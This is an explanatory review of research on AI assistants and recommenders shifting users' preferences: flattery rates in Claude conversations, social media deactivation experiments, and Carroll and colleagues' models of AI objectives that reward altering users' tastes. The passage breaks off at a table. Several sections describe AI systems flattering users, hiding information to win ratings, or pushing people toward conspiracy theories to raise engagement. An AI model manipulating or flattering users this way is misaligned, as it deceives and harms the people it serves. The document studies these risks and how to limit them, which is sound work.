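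Developers can also reduce flattery. Anthropic found flattery in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. The company then trained newer models on invented relationship dilemmas in which users push back. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users in relationship conversations about half as often as its predecessor did, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

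### The missing long-run evidence

Only a few of the trials recorded anything that people did, and none lasted longer than a month.

| Trial | Length | Choices or actions | Stated views and feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One sitting | None | Being in the right, willingness to make amends |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, with a follow-up after two to three weeks | Following advice, as reported by users | Mood and well-being |
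| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Personal details shared, AI suggestions accepted in a test | Closeness, comfort asking for advice |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest trial | Three weeks | Time spent with others, as reported by users | Inclination to ask AI or people, social satisfaction |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | Four weeks | Saying goodbye | Wish for AI companionship, liking, sadness at parting, psychosocial health |

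The trials of repeated use took their last measurements as the conversations ended, so nobody knows whether the stronger wish for AI companionship would have faded after a few weeks without the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is also unclear whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. People now use more capable assistants than GPT-4o or the Llama model that Kirk and colleagues adjusted.

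Companies have years of conversations, but transcripts alone can't establish whether AI assistants steer people's choices. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. The company suggests interviewing people after they receive advice. Interviews would reveal more about what people did, but researchers would need a comparison group with a different adviser, or none, for much longer than a month to find out what people would otherwise have wanted.

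## Are users worse off? The evidence on well-being

Researchers can test whether a platform makes people's lives better or worse without first determining whether it changed their tastes. They usually pay a random group of users to leave the platform for a few weeks and compare them with users who stay. But researchers still have to choose a measure of well-being, and changes in taste can badly distort some common measures.

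### Money, mood, symptoms and regret

Economists often ask how much money a person would accept to give up a service. The answer depends on what the person would do instead, so it rises if the alternatives become less appealing. The viewer who watched twenty clips starts out valuing clips and documentaries equally, at 0.50 each, so she would give up clips for nothing. Afterwards she values a clip at 0.82 and a documentary at 0.18, so she would want compensation worth 0.64 per video. Half of that increase comes from documentaries losing their appeal, but an economist who surveyed her then would count all of it as a benefit of the clips.

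Questions about mood are a safer way to measure well-being when preferences drift, because they don't ask users to rank anything. Anxiety feels much the same to someone who likes video clips as to anyone else. Drift is more likely to distort answers about life satisfaction, since people judge their lives partly by what they have come to expect. For example, the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh became less content once they realised that they were malnourished.

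Clinical symptoms such as depression or lost sleep should also remain fairly reliable measures of well-being when people's tastes change. Scales for addictive use are less reliable because they often include questions about whether people spend longer on their phones than they intended. A woman who plans on one hour and spends two will score worse than a woman who plans on five and spends five. Measures of regret have the same weakness, since someone whose wishes have shifted to match her habits will not regret them.

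### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned 2,897 people to deactivate Facebook or keep using it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated it spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. An overall index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

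After the experiment ended, the people who had spent a month off Facebook used it much less than the control group did and put a lower money value on it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual valuations may therefore overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. That follows if people learned something during their month away, such as that they could keep up with friends by other means. If they had only got used to life without Facebook, the lower valuation is no more reliable than the higher one.

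A much larger experiment followed in 2020. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 for staying off for just the first week, so everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

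Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance after they corrected for the many outcomes they tested. Both effects are small and would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and the effect of leaving Instagram about 15%.

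The averages may hide differences between groups. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. On Facebook, the gains were larger among people over 35. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the differences are more likely to be due to chance.

Participants spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps. Tracking data from some participants showed that leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent all of the saved time on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If these affect mood about as much as Instagram does, the experiment would show almost no effect even if all of them were harmful.

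### How much use people would choose in advance

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tries to measure how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Its model keeps Becker and Murphy's stock of past use, which makes further use more appealing, and adds a temptation term, γ. When the time comes, a person acts as if each unit of use were worth γ more than she thought in advance. Becker and Murphy's rational addict is the special case in which γ is zero and people fully account for how today's use will affect their future wants.

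About 2,000 US adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test whether use was habit-forming, the researchers offered a quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

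The participants had known about the bonus three weeks before it began. A rational addict would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. The participants' early response was only 12% of what the model predicts, and may have been zero. Yet they predicted quite accurately how the bonus would affect their use after it ended. They seem to have understood that they were forming habits but not acted on that knowledge, which fits poorly with the theory that heavy users are following a lifetime plan.

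To test self-control, the researchers let 60% of participants set daily time limits on their own apps, with any change taking effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People without self-control problems would have little reason to pay for a tool that blocks their own phone.

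In the researchers' model, the full effect of self-control problems is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because less use today also weakens the habit. In a rough calculation, simpler than theirs, if each minute cut from daily use eventually weakens the habit enough to cut another 0.54 minutes, a reduction of 22 minutes grows to 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48.

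That estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how habits fade. The survey also helped people set limits that matched their stated ideals, and offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble the US population increased the estimate.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that self-control problems cost US users about $4.62 each every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year in total. But they also cite estimates that a single platform can bring its US users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in benefits a year. People can use a platform more than they would like and still be glad to have it. Excess use also varies widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

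The effects on well-being were again modest. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The 31% is the share of use that people themselves would have wanted to avoid, so it misses any influence on how much they plan to use a platform. If a platform gradually led a woman to want two hours a day, her plan would match her behaviour, and her use would add nothing to the estimate.

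### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Choices can be a poor guide to well-being even when tastes are stable and self-control is perfect. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Their answers depended on who else would be leaving. The table gives the averages for students who used the platform.

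| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after other participants at her university have been asked to deactivate for pay | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at her university, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok looks like a valuable service in the first row, but in the last row the average user would pay to be rid of it, as would 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The two figures differ because the first measures the value of using TikTok against being left out while everyone else uses it, and the last measures it against a campus where all participants have given it up. Taken at face value, they imply that being left out makes the average TikTok user $79 ($55 + $24) worse off over four weeks than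 if all participants had quit. Using TikTok while others do is therefore a sensible choice, because it leaves her only $24 worse off.

People who defend choice as a measure of welfare usually worry about false beliefs or weak self-control. A student who is trapped on TikTok because her friends use it may have neither problem. Her choice shows that she is better off on TikTok than off it while her friends are there, but it doesn't show whether TikTok's existence has been good for her. The same applies to retention, which seemed to reflect more considered choices than clicks do. A company can even increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. The researchers give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android users in green and so make it obvious who lacks an iPhone.

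The students had to imagine a mass deactivation that would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at their university signed up, and on average they gave the Instagram version about a 45% chance. Those who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform even less. Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually fed up with social media. When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, users put a clearly positive value on them, so the result doesn't just reflect a general dislike of technology companies. Some students may still have been willing to pay for a deactivation because they thought TikTok was bad for their classmates rather than for themselves.

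In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students why they used a platform they would rather be without. The students most often mentioned the fear of missing out. The average amount people would pay to remove TikTok rose from $24 to $43 when the researchers included students who did not use it.

This affects how to read the deactivation experiments, in which people left while most of their friends stayed. If missing out made them unhappy, the results understate how much they would gain if everyone left. But a group that leaves together might move to other social apps. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that when peers jointly cut their use of TikTok and Instagram, they spent more time on other social apps than people in earlier experiments who had deactivated alone.

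### The dispute over addiction

In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. As the trials began, Mike Masnick argued in *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (Techdirt, 2026) that the word "addiction" was itself causing harm.

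His main evidence is a pair of studies published in *Scientific Reports*. In a representative sample of adult Instagram users, only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction on a standard scale, but 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted. In the second study, some users read a warning from the US Surgeon General that heavy use is addictive before reflecting on their own use. They then felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut down. Participants reported these feelings just after reading the warning, and may not have gone on to use Instagram any more than before.

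The 2% figure is far below the result of the 2022 experiment, where 41% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Much of the gap probably comes from the studies' different thresholds, since one frequent symptom is far less than a clinical diagnosis requires. The main US diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. Economists also use "addiction" for any habit that people would rather indulge less, even without cravings or withdrawal.

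Sceptics argue instead that most heavy users have strong habits, which particular situations trigger automatically. This explanation fits the lasting effect of the bonus quite well. If it is right, removing the triggers would make more sense than treating people as patients, but the 48 minutes of use would still be unwanted.

Broad estimates of problematic use also need care. *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on research in the *Lancet Psychiatry* which estimates that more than 10% of the world's population has problematic internet use. The researchers blame features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and targeted recommendations. But the category also covers compulsive gambling, shopping and gaming, so 10% is not an estimate of how many people social media feeds have harmed. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review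 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says only that such designs might lead to problematic use, and treats the risks to well-being as potential ones.

Sceptics can also point to the small average effects of quitting and to how they were measured. The 2025 result rests on three survey questions, and people who know they are in a deactivation study may report what they think the researchers expect. Most other research on social media and well-being is weaker still, because it relies on correlations. When Allcott and colleagues applied the standard correlational methods to their own data, the estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The largest experimental estimate, an improvement of 0.47 standard deviations, came from a study of only 140 people.

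A small average effect could still include serious harm to a minority. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of one user in ten by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.06, as in the experiment. The evidence that such a group exists is mixed. In the 2018 experiment, people who started out in a worse emotional state gained more from leaving Facebook. The larger 2020 experiment found no significant difference by initial emotional state or by how heavily people used Facebook.

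### The platform and its algorithm

Someone who deactivates Instagram loses the recommender, her friends' photographs, the comments on her own, and the temptation to check for them, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from the algorithm. Facebook's early history suggests that a social network can do harm without a recommendation algorithm. As Facebook spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations where it arrived, according to a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that Allcott and colleagues discuss.

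Experiments that change only the ranking of posts isolate the algorithm better, and they have detected no effect on general well-being. This is some evidence that the order of posts matters less than being on the platform at all. The evidence is weaker for TikTok than for Facebook, because most of these experiments were on older networks, and short-video apps depend far more on recommendations.

The fear of missing out that keeps students on TikTok may not depend on the algorithm, since a chronological feed of classmates' posts could produce it too. But a recommender trained to bring people back could learn to make them miss out on more when they stay away, for example by promoting posts that everyone will be discussing the next day.

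In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish harmful features from popular ones, both of which can increase the time people spend on an app. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there. Researchers could, for instance, ask users on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week, then compare their answers with what they do when it is on. This would test a single feature while users stay connected to their friends on the app.

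### From weeks to years

The 2020 experiments compared six weeks away with one week, and nobody knows whether the gains would have grown or faded after that. A fresh start may feel good for a month and then become ordinary. Short experiments may also understate the benefits of leaving. Suppose the clip viewer's weights measure how much she enjoys each kind of video. If she gave up clips today, her first documentary would be worth 0.18 to her, and she would seem much worse off. After ten documentaries she would value them at 0.51, and after thirty at 0.82, as much as she now values clips. A trial that ended after five would have covered only the period when she enjoyed documentaries least. This makes it more impressive that people who left Facebook felt slightly better within weeks.

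The bonus experiment gives a rough idea of how fast one kind of change fades. The difference in use shrank from 19 minutes to 12 between one three-week period and the next. At that rate, it would be only about 2 minutes three months later. Three weeks of different behaviour therefore probably has no lasting effect. Ten years might, because over that time people also drop hobbies, lose touch with friends and let skills decline, and six weeks without Instagram won't reverse those losses. We can't learn what long-time users would have been like if they had never joined by comparing those who take a break with those who stay.

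Researchers also can't estimate the long-run effects by scaling up the short-run ones. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram for five weeks improved the emotional state of people in this age group by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because one person leaving for five weeks differs from a whole generation adopting the platform over 15 years.

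The experiments also predate much of what people now use. Short-video feeds have grown a lot since 2020, and trials of AI assistants have lasted no longer than the Facebook trials. The 2022 and 2025 studies recruited only adults, most of whom had probably already formed many of their tastes. If early experiences shape tastes the most, as Lankireddy and colleagues assume in their model, the largest long-run effects may be in people who were too young to take part.

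## Which preferences should count when a person has changed?

The three totals for the viewer who watched twenty clips differ only in whether they use her tastes at the start (10.0), at each moment (13.6) or at the end (16.4). A longer experiment couldn't show which total is right, but a developer who wants a system to help her over several months still has to choose a way to score those months.

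In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of scoring an AI system when people's preferences change. They found that each one either rewards influence that people might object to or stops the system from doing much good.

### Making the person part of the model

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and earns a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The reward function, which scores the actions, stays fixed. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person can change too. A variable θ stands for her "cognitive state", meaning everything about her that affects how she rates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition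 function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be worth 10 to her this year and −100 next year. Each function also covers times when she will feel differently. For example, a man can object now to receiving gambling adverts in future, even if he would enjoy them by then.

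A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is best under a given θ if it earns the most reward when every step is scored using that θ. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ that the system could bring about.

### How to make a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal.

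| Bob's tastes | Value of showing him conspiracies | Value of leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Altered | 100 | −100 |

A recommendation system that serves a user's original tastes should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while one that serves his altered tastes should always show them. No policy is best by both sets of tastes, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

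A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement evaluates each step by the tastes Bob has at that moment. The first push scores −100, because Bob still has his original tastes, and every later push scores 100. Over *n* steps, pushing every time scores 100*n* − 200, and leaving him alone scores 10*n*. Leaving him alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but pushing is better over three, by 100 to 30, and the gap keeps growing. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore always push.

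Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two sets of tastes, where the person can't change back. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best available without it, a system that optimizes over a long enough period will always change the person's tastes.

If the original Bob could increase the penalty beyond −100 to block the change, the altered Bob could raise his own score to bring it about, and neither would have a reason to stop. This weakens the objection that −100 must be too small if the original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist.

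Scoring each step by a person's tastes at the time can even favor a policy she would reject both before and after her tastes change. Suppose she rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers being left alone by 5 points. Over ten steps, leaving her alone scores 50, but influencing her for nine steps and leaving her alone on the tenth scores 185, because she rates everything higher after the change. Von Weizsäcker would reject this sum, since he doesn't think we can compare utilities under different tastes.

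### Judging by the tastes a person started with

Scoring every step by Bob's initial tastes can lock him into them. The system leaves him alone if he starts out as his ordinary self, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because a man whom the system has kept a conspiracy theorist will probably ask to remain one.

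Lock-in can also affect whole populations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that when values shift between generations, systems that stick closely to people's past preferences become steadily less aligned.

Serving a person's initial tastes doesn't guarantee that those tastes will stay the same, either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to write, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate it. An assistant that served his initial tastes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each further step would be worth −10 by his new tastes.

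### Eight ways to keep score

The table covers all eight objectives. The last two columns give the best policy under each objective when Bob and Derek start with their original tastes and the system looks more than two steps ahead (except under the myopic objective).

| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails | Push Bob? | Push Derek? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, by the tastes held at that moment | Creates tastes that are easier to satisfy | Yes | No |
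| Final | Every step, by the tastes held at the end | Permits any influence that people end up approving of | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | Every step, by the tastes held at the start | Locks people in, or pushes them into lives they come to hate | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Each step, by the tastes the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people to develop further | No | Yes |
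| Constrained real-time | The same as real-time, but only if tastes develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves little to do | No | No |
| Myopic | The next step only, by current tastes | Ignores delayed harm | No | Yes |
| Privileged | Every step, by one set of tastes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Results at least as good as inaction by every set of tastes the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction | No | No |

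Some current training methods roughly resemble these objectives. For example, people rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, which is close to the final objective. Training on these ratings can reward the chatbot for winning people over by flattery or by hiding information.

Most recommenders are closer to the myopic objective, which rewards clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. YouTube looked into training over longer periods partly for this reason. Longer periods can capture that loss, but they can also reward slower kinds of influence, such as building an addictive habit. It also isn't always obvious whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developer keeps retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving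 like a system that plans the whole session.

Only three of the objectives can leave both men alone. The privileged objective does so with a suitable choice of tastes, and the constrained and unambiguous-improvement objectives do so by having the system do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues describe another case with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates nudges at 100, including nudges at times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob. It would be easy to pick an objective that gives the right answer for Bob, but any objective that uses only the numbers will give the same answer for Diana. To treat the two cases differently, a developer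 has to use some further fact, such as that conspiracy theories are false or that exercise is good for people.

### When every possible self must benefit

The unambiguous-improvement objective is meant to avoid choosing between a person's tastes. It rules out any policy that is worse than doing nothing according to even one set of tastes the system could bring about. From the remaining policies, it selects one that no other policy can beat according to some tastes without doing worse according to others. This rule is much stricter than the one for an improvement path, which only has to satisfy the tastes held at each step.

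The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

The rule can be extremely restrictive for a video feed. Suppose the clip viewer would otherwise see ten clips and ten documentaries, and a long run of either kind would make her prefer that kind. If she came to prefer clips, she would consider any feed with fewer than ten clips worse than the even mix, and if she came to prefer documentaries, she would consider any feed with more than ten clips worse. The rule therefore permits only the even mix, because any preference she could develop is enough to rule out a change, even if the system would never lead her to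 develop it.

Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule for this reason. Inaction always satisfies it, so they expect the rule to lead to inaction in many real situations. They also regard some influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if none of a system's possible actions counts as a clear improvement, its developers should consider whether to build it at all.

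It is also unclear what inaction means for a feed, which has to put something at the top. The default could be the newest post, the most popular post or a random one, and each would influence people differently.

### Philosophers on changing selves

Carroll and colleagues place their work in a long debate about how to make choices that will change the person making them. Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives timelessly, without judging from any particular moment, and concluded that in practice they can't, because every judgement happens at some time. An AI assistant isn't living the person's life, so it may be better placed to take a timeless view, but it would still need a rule for weighing one period of that life against another.

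Parfit also discussed two theories of rational choice that treat future desires differently. According to the present-aim theory, a person should act on her current aims and give no special weight to those she will have later. According to the self-interest theory, she should do what will be best for her in the long run, even if she doesn't want it now. Derek's case raises the same problem for past desires. If he no longer wants to be a poet, he has no reason to write under the present-aim theory, but the initial objective still gives his old ambition full weight.

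Krister Bykvist argues that people facing such choices should consider who they might become and how each future self would rate the life they were living, rather than judge from a single moment. Taylor could use this approach, because the future cook and the future teacher are both reasonable judges. It works less well for Bob, because the conspiracy theorist's approval is a product of the influence in question.

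L. A. Paul is more pessimistic. She is known for her work on transformative experiences, which change people so deeply that they come to care about different things. She thinks decisions that change a person in this way have no rational basis.

Richard Pettigrew disagrees, and proposes that people take a weighted average of what their different selves value, which resembles mindset flexibility in the theory of chosen preferences. In Bob's case, whether to push him then depends on the weights. If the altered Bob has weight *w* and the original Bob has 1 − *w*, each push is worth 200*w* − 100 and each step of leaving him alone is worth 10 − 110*w*, so pushing is better if *w* is above about 0.35. The same threshold applies to Diana, so anyone who wants to nudge her and leave Bob alone must give her energetic self more weight than Bob's conspiracy-theorist self.

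Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal is a significant advance, but they doubt that anyone knows how to set the weights. If a person resets the weights at every decision, she could keep abandoning her plans, even if the weights are sensible. Paul was not convinced by the proposal either.

Pettigrew also addresses cases in which someone else influences a person's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objects that this would permit a nudge that worked by manipulating people's preferences, and suggests requiring that they approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' strictest rule extends this test to long series of actions and to all the selves a person might become. The before-and-after test is easier to apply because it requires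 the approval of only two selves, both of whom will actually exist.

### Asking people what they want to want

The eight objectives score what the system does, but they don't let people say directly which changes in themselves they would welcome, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Such a wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change.

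Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender can't respect its users without knowing which preferences they want to have. Some people are glad that a music service changed their taste, and others resent it. Even an exact measure of how much the service changed their tastes would not show which changes were welcome. People also have guilty pleasures, such as a film they love but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so many dishes contain them. A system that kept mushrooms out of his recipes would satisfy his current tastes but leave him with a preference he wants to lose.

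This approach can give the trainer a reason to nudge Diana that the numbers alone can't. If she has told it that she wants to become someone who enjoys exercise, that reason doesn't depend on how she feels on the sofa. If the original Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, the recommender has a reason to leave him alone. The approach can also account for how a change happens. A woman might be happy to learn to like opera from a friend or a course, but object if an app got her to like it by hiding everything else.

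Ashton and Franklin add that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but probably won't change her wish to be healthy.

That stability has limits even without AI. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in sessions spread over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them or just been tired, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which. A system that learned from the later answers could therefore be following either better judgement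 or fatigue.

AI can also move the values that people use to judge their own preferences. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations shifted people's moral judgements and that the shift remained 14 days later. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people used a chatbot as a thinking partner, with no attempt to persuade them and no mention of values. Their priorities moved towards personal concerns. The shift was about as large as in experiments designed to change values, but it had faded by the next task. The chatbots in the first study pushed people's judgements in a chosen direction, which may explain why the change lasted longer. Neither study asked people which preferences they would like to have, so both provide indirect evidence that meta-preferences can drift.

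Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could get around their proposal by changing meta-preferences first, and say nobody knows how easily it could do this. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, is less worried. He argues that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that second-order preferences remain a usable standard unless they change too. If the clip viewer watches more clips every month and still wishes she watched fewer, her wish is good evidence that something has gone wrong. Bob is harder to protect because his second-order preferences might well change along with his ordinary ones. Someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may also become proud of seeing through the official story.

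Some tests of whether a person endorses a change have the same weakness. Kanwal and Tran propose several limits based on meta-preferences. One is that a person should endorse what happened to her, judging by the preferences she ends up with. On its own, this limit would let a system convert Bob. Another is that a system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against each other, but a thoroughly converted Bob might have less inner conflict than most people. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how far a system may shift someone's preferences, which would protect Bob better.

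Even a stable meta-preference shouldn't always take priority. Franklin and colleagues note that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man may vaguely wish he liked serious novels but get great pleasure from thrillers. People may also feel that their emotional choices express who they are better than their considered ones do.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that meta-preferences can't replace moral judgement. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons for it, so it can't distinguish progress from arbitrary change. A record of preferences in societies that stopped accepting slavery would show only that people came to rank it lower. Meta-preferences have the same problem, because they are also rankings, of preferences rather than options. Someone raised to obey, like the wife in Marilyn Friedman's example,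 could have obedience as their highest wish.

### Where the answers agree

Despite these disputes, most of the approaches lead to the same conclusion in many ordinary cases. If a woman asks an assistant to help her enjoy exercise and is glad a year later that it did, her earlier tastes, her later tastes and her meta-preference all support the change, which Elster would call character planning. The strictest rule might still forbid the change if the system could also have turned her into someone who hated exercise.

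Most of them also accept changes that come from learning the facts. A man who stops wanting a supplement because he learns it doesn't work has a better-informed preference. In their study of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues told their AI classifier not to count such corrections as distortions of a user's values. They also excluded cases in which a user had thought over an AI's view and felt it had become her own. The second exclusion is riskier, because Bob might say the same after his conversion.

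There is similar agreement about a change that someone would have refused beforehand and wishes she could undo, such as a gambling habit that began with an app's recommendations. This could count as a success only by the real-time total, and only if she enjoyed the bets enough while making them.

The approaches disagree when a person would have refused a change beforehand but welcomes it afterwards, as Bob and Diana would. Someone then has to decide whether to trust the later approval, which requires judging how the change happened or what it led to. This is fairly easy for Bob, who has come to believe false things. It is harder when a woman has asked her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and months later sincerely asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger.

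The clip viewer's case may be more common than any of these. She liked clips and documentaries equally at the start, so she had no reason to refuse the change, and she is content now. She may never have thought about which of the two she would like to prefer. An app could ask her, but she might form a view only when asked, and the wording could affect it.

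## Can systems be built and governed to keep drift acceptable?

Developers can try to predict how a new feed would change a viewer's tastes without first deciding which of those tastes should count. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose making this prediction before anyone uses the feed, then training the system to keep the predicted shift small.

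### Forecasting the shift before release

Their method learns from the records platforms already keep of what each user saw and chose. A neural network learns to predict a user's next choice by estimating her current preferences from her history. A fixed formula called a choice model then converts those preferences into the chance that she picks each item on offer. Since the network makes a new estimate after every choice, it also learns how preferences tend to move in response to recommendations.

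A company can then test a new recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender makes a recommendation to a simulated user, the network and the choice model produce her response, and that response is added to her history before the next recommendation. Repeating this many times forecasts how her tastes would develop. The forecast is more trustworthy if the original records come from several recommenders, because a new one may change users' tastes in ways that a single old one never did.

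A forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define that. They name some "safe shifts", meaning changes they see little reason to worry about, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

distance = the sum, over all steps *t*, of the expected value of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ)

Here *x* is the item the user chooses, *u* is her tastes under the recommender, and *s* is the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying *x* by either set of tastes gives the item's value to her by those tastes. For the viewer who watched twenty clips, the simplest safe shift is no shift. Her clips were worth 13.6 by her tastes at the time and 10.0 by the tastes she started with, so the distance is 3.6. The measure depends only on what she watches, so it doesn't reflect her falling interest in documentaries.

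Nobody can observe real preferences to check the estimates, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. These users follow a version of the theory of chosen preferences, in which people lean towards tastes they expect to be able to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave recommenders an incentive to shift users towards those tastes. The table shows how each recommender's choices scored according to three sets of tastes. The researchers trained the penalised systems on the total of all three scores and the others on only the first.

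| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
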